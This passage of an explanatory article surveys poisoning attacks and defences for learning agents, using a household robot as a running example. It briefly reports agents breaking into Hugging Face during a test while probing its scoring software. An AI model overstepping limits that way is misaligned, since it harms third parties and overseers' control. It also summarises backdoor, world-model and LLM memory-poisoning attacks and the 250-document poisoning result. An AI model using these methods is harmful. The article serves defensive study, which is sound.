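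The table compares random choice with least-confidence uncertainty sampling when 1% of the pool is altered. It covers only the more effective of two kinds of pattern, and each figure is an average over ten target classes.

| Images | Altered images selected, random choice | Altered images selected, least confidence | Attack success, random choice | Attack success, least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
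| Ordinary objects | 9.4% | 82.0% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Clothing | 10.1% | 76.0% | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| House numbers | 11.0% | 88.6% | 84.4% | 94.1% |

The paper's headline success rate of up to 94% comes from the house numbers, where random choice already gave 84%. The ordinary objects are better evidence that the selection rule matters. With only 0.5% of that pool altered, the success rate was 48.2% with least confidence and 16.4% with random choice.

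The paper also reports a 43% improvement over random choice, but no single comparison in its results matches that figure. The largest gap is 41.5 percentage points, on house numbers with 0.5% altered, and it depends on an unusually low result of 51.1% for random choice. Three other results for random choice in that setting were between 65% and 74%.

Getting altered images selected was not always enough for the attack to work. The second kind of pattern failed on the house numbers even when the classifier trained on every altered image. Its success rate stayed at about 10%, roughly what one would expect with ten classes and no backdoor.

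Zhi and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model. When they prepared the images using a different model, the classifier selected those images, and the attack succeeded, no more often than under random selection. Models with similar accuracy were uncertain about different images, so the attacker had to know both the selection rule and which images the target model would be uncertain about.

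The share of altered objects the learner chose also depended on its exact selection rule. The team had adjusted the images to raise the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which also made the least-confidence rule more likely to select them. A learner that selected by margin, the gap between the two most likely labels, chose only 27% of the altered objects. The researchers suggest randomising or combining selection rules as a defence, much as Miller and colleagues did, but did not test it.

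Timing also limited the attack. On the ordinary objects, least-confidence sampling selected 81.9% of the altered images in the first round and almost none of the rest in the next nine, probably because training had changed which images the classifier labeled with low confidence. But the backdoor did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean images, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed it.

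### Altered experience that causes little surprise

An attacker can also use data that doesn't surprise the agent. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked TD-MPC2, an agent that uses its world model to simulate many sequences of actions and carries out the first step of the best one. The model had already trained on a million clean records and was about to train on 5,000 more. The attacker could alter up to 500 of the new records, changing what each one showed happening next but not the action or the reward.

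The SWAAP attack altered outcomes to push an agent's model towards a slightly wrong version of the environment in which bad plans looked good. It kept the altered outcomes about as far from the model's predictions as real outcomes usually are.

Small changes can do harm if they are all in the same direction. The braking measurements from the flat with smoother floors were each barely more surprising than a local measurement, but together they biased the robot's estimate. An attacker can create such a bias on purpose.

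In 12 simulated tasks, SWAAP lowered the agent's average score by 4% to 25%, with a median of about 11%. The score fell most for a simulated running dog, from 637 to 478. Changes that pushed the model in a random direction did less harm than SWAAP's carefully designed ones on ten tasks but more on the other two.

Hu and colleagues then tested a detector that added up unusually large prediction errors over each sequence of records. They compared attacks that limited surprise loosely with attacks that limited it strictly:

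| Task and limit on surprise | Poisoned sequences flagged | Clean sequences flagged | Overall score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object, loose | 40% | 6% | 0.864 |
| Pushing an object, strict | 8% | 6% | 0.509 |
| Walking, loose | 20% | 10% | 0.665 |
| Walking, strict | 10% | 10% | 0.520 |

The attacks under the loose limit were easier to detect, which fits the warning by Miller, Xiang and Kesidis that a stronger attack may also be easier to notice. The detector did little better than guessing under the strict limit. But the walking test used only ten poisoned and ten clean sequences.

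A second defence discarded the 20% of records with the largest prediction errors before each training update, but this made the attack more damaging. In a walking test with the strict limit, the attack reduced the score from 866 to 521 without this defence and to 183 with it. Scores varied by more than 300 points between episodes, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Hu and colleagues suspect that the defence was removing clean records. If it removed 1,000 clean records out of 5,000 and no altered ones, the altered share would rise from 10% to 12.5%, and the robot would also lose its most informative real surprises.

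The attack did have a measurable effect after training. On the pushing task, the model's relative prediction error roughly doubled, from 0.080 to 0.171. A robot that tracked its errors could notice the change, but by then it would already be acting on the damaged model.

The main tests assumed an attacker who knew the model's parameters and could write to its training log. The attacker also altered the compressed states that the model works with, which is easier than producing convincing camera images. In a preliminary test without access to the model's parameters, average scores still fell by 18% to 19%, but scores varied by more than that between episodes. All the tasks were simulated, and the attack made the agent perform worse but did not steer it towards any particular action.

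Even with these limits, the results show that rejecting surprising data is not a sufficient defence. A robot that did this would discard both the false bump from the loose wire and the real collision with the glass door, but would accept records altered to look ordinary.

### False notes in an agent's memory

Many agents built on language models keep notes between tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such notes, describes an agent that retrieves relevant notes before each task and writes new ones afterwards. If an attacker places a false claim in something the agent reads during one task, the agent may store the claim and rely on it later. The attacker does not need to change the agent's instructions, its memory software or anything it reads in later tasks.

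For example, a language model that plans the robot's routes might read on a web page that a building's glass doors now always stand open, and save a note saying so. The following week, the model might retrieve the note and send the robot through the lobby, even if the page is gone by then.

A false claim on a page can affect the agent's later behavior if the agent stores the claim, retrieves it for a later request and acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these steps separately, because an attack can fail at any of them. The attack can work even if the agent stores only a summary, as long as the summary keeps the claim's meaning. If each step happened half the time, and the steps and pages were independent, a single false page would succeed 12.5% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed about 74%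 of the time.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes three attacks that researchers have demonstrated on agents' memory. In AgentPoison, a false memory took over an agent's actions. In MINJA, carefully written prompts led agents to carry out a harmful plan and then save it. In Zombie Agents, agents that searched the web stored instructions from malicious pages, and retrieving those instructions changed the agents' behaviour.

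Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to store and retrieve notes more readily were easier to exploit. They also found that existing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, did not cover memory poisoning.

Storing fewer notes may not solve the problem. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to get past memory systems that keep only selected information. It also describes this research as at an early stage and criticises earlier work for its simplifying assumptions.

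A memory that favoured surprising claims might be especially easy to poison, because it would favour falsehoods that contradict everything the agent knows. These papers don't establish that conjecture, but they do show a weakness in keeping doubtful reports in a language model's prompt instead of training on them. If the agent also saves a report as a fact, the report can return in a later prompt, perhaps without the context that made it doubtful.

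### How many poisoned examples are enough

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and added documents designed to create a backdoor.

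The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, when a model that has already learned from a large dataset trains further on a smaller one. The figure usually quoted from this work is 250 documents, which at 1,000 tokens each would make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest.

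An attacker therefore doesn't need a learner that favours surprising inputs. But if the number of poisoned documents a model must train on is roughly fixed, the way its training data is selected affects how many the attacker has to plant. If the model trains on a random tenth of the available text, the attacker has to plant about 2,500 poisoned documents for 250 to be included. If it trains on the most surprising tenth, and every poisoned document qualifies, planting 250 is enough. The experiments on small images make this plausible, but they don't show that it would work for a large language model.

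The later results from Hu and colleagues suggest that extra clean data can still help. In their walking test, 500 altered records reduced the score from 866 to 521 when the agent trained on 5,000 records, but only to 679 when it trained on 25,000. The damage did not depend only on the share of altered records, since altering 250 of 5,000 records (5%) reduced the score only to 739, less than altering 500 of 25,000 (2%) did. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, and lowering an agent's score is a different aim from planting a backdoor.

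### Wasting a curious agent's time

An attacker who can't reach an agent's records might still be able to change what it encounters. If the robot explores by seeking prediction errors, the attacker could deliberately cause the noisy-TV problem by putting a flickering screen in the hall. No attack of this kind seems to have been published.

Existing experiments suggest that a screen showing random noise would distract a robot that uses a simple exploration bonus. In Bhaskara and Wang's half-noisy grid, the agent rewarded for prediction error had almost stopped visiting the learnable half by the end. But Bhaskara and Wang built the noise into the environment as a test. A real attacker would have to get the screen into the robot's home and keep the owner from switching the screen off.

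The closest published attacks corrupt the agent's reward. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) studied an attacker who sometimes interferes when an agent reaches its goal, and how the agent's exploration strategy affects the damage.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved that an attacker who adapts to the learner's internal state can force a chosen behaviour in polynomial time, while a simple attack that doesn't adapt takes exponential time. For example, when n = 20, an attack that takes n² steps needs 400, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a million. The paper also proved that a sufficiently restricted attacker cannot change what the agent learns to do.

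An exploration bonus is also a reward, and the agent calculates it from its observations. Someone who controls those observations might therefore control part of the reward without access to the reward signal. Whether the 2020 proof extends to this case is an open question.

Better bonuses should make the attack harder. If a robot were rewarded for learning progress on new observations, the attacker would have to replace the flicker with something like the endless nature films to keep it watching.

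Bonuses that subtract estimated noise might have the opposite weakness, since they can keep a robot away from places where it overestimates the noise. In principle, a burglar could hang a flickering light beside the back door so that the robot never learns how that door normally looks.

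## How can an agent learn from anomalies without being harmed or manipulated?

A robot that investigates surprises faces two dangers. It may cause damage while investigating, for example by falling down the stairs when it drives to the edge to test its wheels' grip. It may also learn from false data that somebody has planted, such as a forged log. Either can happen without the other, so they call for different safeguards.

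An agent's search for information can also harm other people. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked.

### Exploring under a cost limit

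One way to prevent damage is to give the robot a budget for it. Designers assign a cost to each kind of accident, and the robot looks for the most informative plan whose expected cost stays within a limit, d. Its world model may be wrong about the costs, so the limit has to hold in every model that its data have not ruled out:

maximise expected information gain, subject to expected cost ≤ d in every plausible model

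Suppose d is 1, and somebody has put a new rug near the stairs. Three plausible models differ on how slippery it is.

| Plan | Expected information gain | Cost if the rug grips | Cost if it slips a little | Cost if it slips a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the hall again | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test the edge of the rug | 0.5 bits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Drive across the rug | 1.2 bits | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

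A robot that averages the three models expects a cost of 0.8 from driving across, so it drives across. A robot that applies the limit to each model has to test the edge first. If the test rules out the slipperiest model, the highest predicted cost of driving across falls to 0.3, and the robot can drive across next time.

*ActSafe*, an algorithm that Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues (2024) developed, turns this idea into a procedure:

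1. The agent starts with at least one policy that its designers know to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or human demonstrations.
2. It fits a world model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, and treats every model within the error bars as plausible.
3. It calculates the expected cost of each candidate policy under the worst plausible model, and discards the policy if that cost exceeds the limit.
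4. From the remaining policies it chooses the one that should pass through the most uncertain situations, measured by adding up the error bars along the route.
5. It follows that policy for one episode, adds the results to its data and refits the model. The error bars shrink, so more policies pass the test in step 3.
6. After a set number of episodes it starts maximising the task reward instead, under the same cost limit.

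The error bars in step 4 are a proxy for expected information gain. If a measurement has Gaussian noise, the gain is ½ log₂(1 + σ²/noise²), where σ is the model's own uncertainty. The gain is 0.5 bits when σ equals the noise and 1.66 bits when σ is three times the noise. If the noise is constant, measurements are therefore most informative where the error bars are widest.

The team proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also proved that after enough episodes the agent finds a policy close to the best one it can reach by expanding outwards from its safe start. The number of episodes required can be large, and in their formula it grows by a factor of at least 64 when the length of an episode doubles. If every policy between the robot's present routes and a useful ramp looks too risky, the robot may never learn to use the ramp.

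The proof assumes a safe starting policy, Gaussian noise of known size, and smooth dynamics from a family of functions whose complexity has a known bound. It limits only the expected cost. If falling downstairs is assigned a cost of 100, a policy with a 1% chance of a fall has an expected cost of 1, which is within the example's limit.

In two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe stayed within the safety limits during ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on its average model and an exploration method with no safety rule both broke the limits. However, ActSafe ended with a lower task reward, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

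For tasks with camera images, the team replaced the error bars with an ensemble of neural networks and let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data before counting its accidents. After that, the agent exceeded the safety limits much less than rival methods did, but it still exceeded them sometimes. The proof doesn't cover this version, which can fail at the glass door. If every network in the ensemble predicts an open passage, none of the plausible models will predict a collision, so the safety rule will permit the move and the robot will drive into the glass.

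### Two successors

Finding the worst plausible model is generally intractable, so in practice ActSafe approximates it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that such approximations sacrifice the original guarantee. Their method draws a number of complete models at random and requires the policy to be safe in each one. It works if at least one sample is close to the truth, so the question is how many to draw. If a random sample has probability p of being close enough, the number needed for confidence 1 − δ is

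log δ / log(1 − p)

Reaching 99% confidence takes 44 samples when p is one in ten and 4,603 when p is one in 1,000. The team acknowledges that its bound can be large but reports that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

The same method drops the exploration bonus. The agent maximises its task reward but must collect a minimum amount of information along the way, so it explores only when the most rewarding route would provide too little. A household robot would test the rug on its way to the charger instead of spending a week testing rugs.

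In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep a cautious policy ready to take over. Before each action, their agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further harm if it took the action and then handed control to the cautious policy. If the total is over the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. With a limit of 1 and 0.4 already incurred, the agent would go ahead on an estimate of 0.5 but not 0.7. The researchers prove that the limit holds in every episode with high probability, again provided that the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

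The agent trains on simulated runs in its world model, and a run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The agent then gets only the reward it could expect from the cautious policy, so it learns to find better strategies that don't trigger a takeover.

All three methods require some information about safety before they start. Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", since nothing would guarantee that even the first action is safe.

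### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that starts with no such knowledge but must still find the best policy will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated.

Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents, which must eventually do as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment a computer could simulate. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible there. But it forces the agent to keep experimenting.

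Suppose the robot has driven off the top step 50 times, been repaired each time, and decided never to do it again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. If the robot never makes that attempt, it falls short of the best possible result in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of attempts and to any course of action, so an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring.

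If each attempt has at least a small probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this upper limit is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. The agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitation.

The theorem assumes that the agent can't already earn close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that could would have no reason to try anything else. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. They add that the theorem's conclusion also holds for the existing asymptotically optimal agents without this assumption.

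Being "incapacitated" need not be as bad as it sounds. A gate across the stairs would make a fall impossible, and the robot could still clean the rest of the flat. The paper notes that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but argues that for an advanced agent in the real world the loss of capacity would be huge.

The theorem doesn't apply to ActSafe because ActSafe rules out many environments in advance and aims only for the best policy it can reach safely. An agent can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by deciding that further exploration isn't worth the risk, as an ideal Bayesian agent sometimes does. Or its owner can limit how much harm a mistake can cause in its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting a child explore where it might break an arm but not its neck. The robot arm in PlayWorld could play unsupervised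 for hours partly because it was working at a table with ordinary objects.

### Letting somebody else explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes hands control to a mentor and watches. It is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information about the environment and the mentor's habits. The rest of the time, it does whatever it currently believes will bring the most reward.

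Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. The paper proves this, and also that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. It doesn't prove that Mentee is safe. The agent may still generalise badly and destroy itself while doing what it thinks is best, and the scheme relies on a mentor who can be trusted not to do anything disastrous.

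The test was a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers, and traps that gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

An agent can ask for help less often when each answer applies to more situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either ask a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary, harmless setting, the agent's rate of asking can fall towards zero while it does almost as well as the mentor.

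*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the positive result to environments with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. The agent transfers knowledge between similar states, and the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of steps it takes. If it grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the robot would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million.

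Asking doesn't help with the glass door, because the robot won't ask about a doorway that looks familiar.

### Limiting the influence of one source

A hostile source does the most harm when the learner accepts everything it offers. The 5,000 most surprising records that the robot trained on could include 250 forged ones, or 5% of the total. If all the forgeries came from one source, and the robot accepted at most 50 records from any source, that share would drop to 1%. Choosing some records at random, as the mixed selection rules do, also dilutes forgeries, and robust weighting limits how much an extreme reading can change an estimate. Neither protects much against SWAAP, whose altered records looked ordinary.

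Limiting the number of records from each source may be safer than limiting each source's share of the data. If about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size, a source restricted to 1% of a very large dataset could still supply far more than that. With a limit of ten documents per source, the attacker would need 25 sources. This limit helps only if new sources are hard to create.

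Voting puts a firmer limit on the damage forged records can do. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, describe an earlier method that splits the training data into portions, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes the majority vote. Each forged record affects only one portion, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 51 classifiers classify a doorway, 40 as closed and 11 as open. An attacker who forged 14 records could at most bring the vote to 26 against 25, and the result would still be "closed".

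The same voting also suppresses real anomalies. The robot's one record of a glass door reaches only one classifier, which the other 50 can outvote.

### Waiting for confirmation

Instead of discounting a surprising report, the robot can wait until other sources confirm it. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of a large number of sources. The robot picks three at random and believes a report only if all three confirm it. A false report then gets through with probability

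0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

compared with 10% if one source were enough.

Requiring three confirmations delays learning about real changes. If someone reports on a doorway every two days on average, the robot hears about a new glass door after about two days but waits about six for three reports. The attacker can also block true reports by denying them. All three sources are honest only 73% of the time, so 27% of real changes would fail the test. Requiring only two of the three to confirm would accept 97% of real changes but raise false acceptance to 2.8%.

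The 0.1% figure holds only if the robot chooses which sources to ask. If it accepts any claim that three sources volunteer, an attacker who controls ten of the 100 sources can supply three whenever he likes. Even when the robot chooses, an attacker who makes 1,000 separate false claims has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Copying does even more damage. Suppose that sometimes all three sources merely repeat one original, which the attacker controls 10% of the time.

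| How often the three sources repeat one original | False reports accepted |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% |
| 1% of the time | 0.2% |
| 10% of the time | 1.1% |
| 50% of the time | 5.1% |
| Always | 10% |

Copying in one case out of 100 doubles the risk. If copying happens half the time, the second and third confirmations only reduce the original 10% risk by about half.

Sources can also fail for the same reason when no one is trying to deceive the agent. A second camera would miss the same glass, so two cameras that both show an open passage are closer to one independent source than to two. The bumper fails for different reasons, so its evidence is more useful than another hundred images.

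The robot can often gather that evidence itself. If a note warns of a glass door, the robot can check by approaching slowly enough that a collision would do no harm. The limit on how much harm it may risk determines which claims it can check alone and which need a mentor or more reports.

An agent should also require more confirmation for beliefs that would do more harm if they were wrong. A robot that wrongly believes a doorway has glass in it will take a detour, but if it wrongly believes the glass has gone, it could crash and break. It seems reasonable for the robot to slow down after one report of glass and to wait for three reports that the glass has gone before speeding up again. But an attacker could exploit that caution by reporting glass everywhere, so even minor precautions should expire if nothing confirms the reports that prompted them.

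### Testing an update before accepting it

The robot can also test a batch of data by training a copy of its model on it, comparing the copy with the old model on records that no outsider could have altered, and keeping the copy only if it passes. This test would have a good chance of catching an attack like SWAAP, which roughly doubled the attacked model's prediction error on one task.

A small test set will miss subtle damage. With 250 trusted records and an error rate of 5%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 1.4 percentage points, so a true rise to 7% could easily pass unnoticed. A model with a backdoor could even get a perfect score if none of the trusted records contained the attacker's pattern.

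The copy should pass as long as it does not score noticeably worse on the trusted records. If those records come from the three original flats, learning about glass doors will not improve the score, so a rule that required improvement would reject the update the robot needs. Even the weaker rule can block real learning after a change point, when the trusted records describe the home as it used to be.

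### What can be proved

Balcan and colleagues study a learner that gives a number, η, with each prediction. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the family of rules the learner considers and an attacker has altered at most a fraction η of the training data. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows in advance which case the learner will judge and targets only that case.

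The true rule fits all the clean data, so it can differ from the altered data only on the altered examples, which make up at most a fraction η of the total. It is therefore among the rules whose error on the altered data is η or less. If all those rules give the same answer for a new input, that answer is correct. If their answers differ, the learner gives no guarantee at that level.

Suppose the robot fits through every gap wider than 40 centimetres, and it has 1,000 results for widths spread evenly between 30 and 50 centimetres, or 50 per centimetre. It must tolerate up to ten altered results (η = 1%). If no results have been altered, every threshold between 39.8 and 40.2 centimetres disagrees with at most ten of them, so the robot can guarantee its answer for every gap outside that range.

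If an attacker changes the ten narrowest successes into failures, the threshold appears to be 40.2, and the thresholds with ten errors or fewer run from 40.0 to 40.4. The attack shifts the range in which the robot declines to answer but doesn't make any of its guaranteed answers wrong.

The guarantee also holds for out-of-distribution inputs, as long as the same rule still applies to them. Balcan and colleagues show that no learner could guarantee much more. They also extend the approach to active learning, even when the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt as the learner requests their labels. If no rule in the family is perfect, the guarantee is weaker, and the learner can be wrong, but only where every low-error rule is also wrong.

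However, this would guarantee almost nothing for a world model built from a large neural network. Such networks can fit nearly any set of labels, so those with low training error could disagree about almost every new input. The paper's fast algorithm is for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, and for data from a well-behaved family of distributions.

An agent that learns continually must also guard against an attacker who watches it learn. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that receives a poisoned example with a fixed probability at each step. The attacker can see how the model has developed so far and may choose any example from a permitted set.

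The permitted set matters even for a simple average. If 5% of the robot's braking measurements are false, and a false measurement can be at most 20 centimetres too long, the attacker can raise the average by up to 1 centimetre. More data won't remove this error as long as 5% of it is still false. Without the 20-centimetre limit, the attacker could raise the average by any amount.

For other learners, the team obtains a bound with a bookkeeping function, λ, which assigns a number to every possible state of the model. The attacker's average harm over a long run can't exceed the highest possible value of

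harm now + expected λ after the update − λ now

for any state of the model and any permitted example. This works because the λ added at one step is subtracted at the next, so over a long run only the harm is left. Any λ gives a valid bound, but a badly chosen one gives a bound too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, for which they can compute the best choice.

They tested the bounds on linear classifiers that distinguished pairs of images, such as the digits 1 and 7, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. None of the attacks they tried did more harm than the bound allowed. They also used the bounds to choose learning rates and other settings, and found that poor settings left a learner much more exposed to attack. But they have worked out the bounds only for estimating averages and for linear models, and leave deep networks to future work. The bounds also limit average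 harm over a long run, which gives little indication of how much harm an attacker could do in a single week.

### Training on the attacks

The most direct way to learn from an attack is to train on it. Losing to a weak opponent is among the most surprising things that can happen to a strong game program, and the best-documented case is the Go program KataGo. KataGo learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In the 2022 study *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

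That program won by creating circular patterns of stones that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. According to *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), it beat KataGo in more than 77% of games even when KataGo searched 2,048 positions per move, although it otherwise played worse than a human amateur.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the circular attack was already under way. They later added patterns that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This training gradually made KataGo immune to the original attacker. When the researchers trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker started winning again, but it needed more computing for each gain in its win rate than an attack on an undefended version did. *Adversarial Policies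 Beat Superhuman Go AIs* therefore suggested that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing.

A later study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), found that the defence had not achieved this. Its new attackers beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One attacker, which used no circular patterns, won 91% of games against the 2023 network when that network searched 512 positions per move. It repeatedly induced KataGo to give away two stones. This attack was less effective against deeper search than the circular ones were, but a human expert could reproduce the new attacks without a computer's help.

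*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Training the network on attacks cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks at the main weak point dropped by 96%. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the improved network, then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

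In both cases the learner had learned a great deal from its surprises, but only about the attacks it had seen. KataGo's developers could keep adding new losing positions because losing a game of Go does no harm. A household robot can rehearse attacks in a simulator in the same way, but it will face the attacks nobody thought to simulate in somebody's home, where the cost limit and the bumper still have to work.
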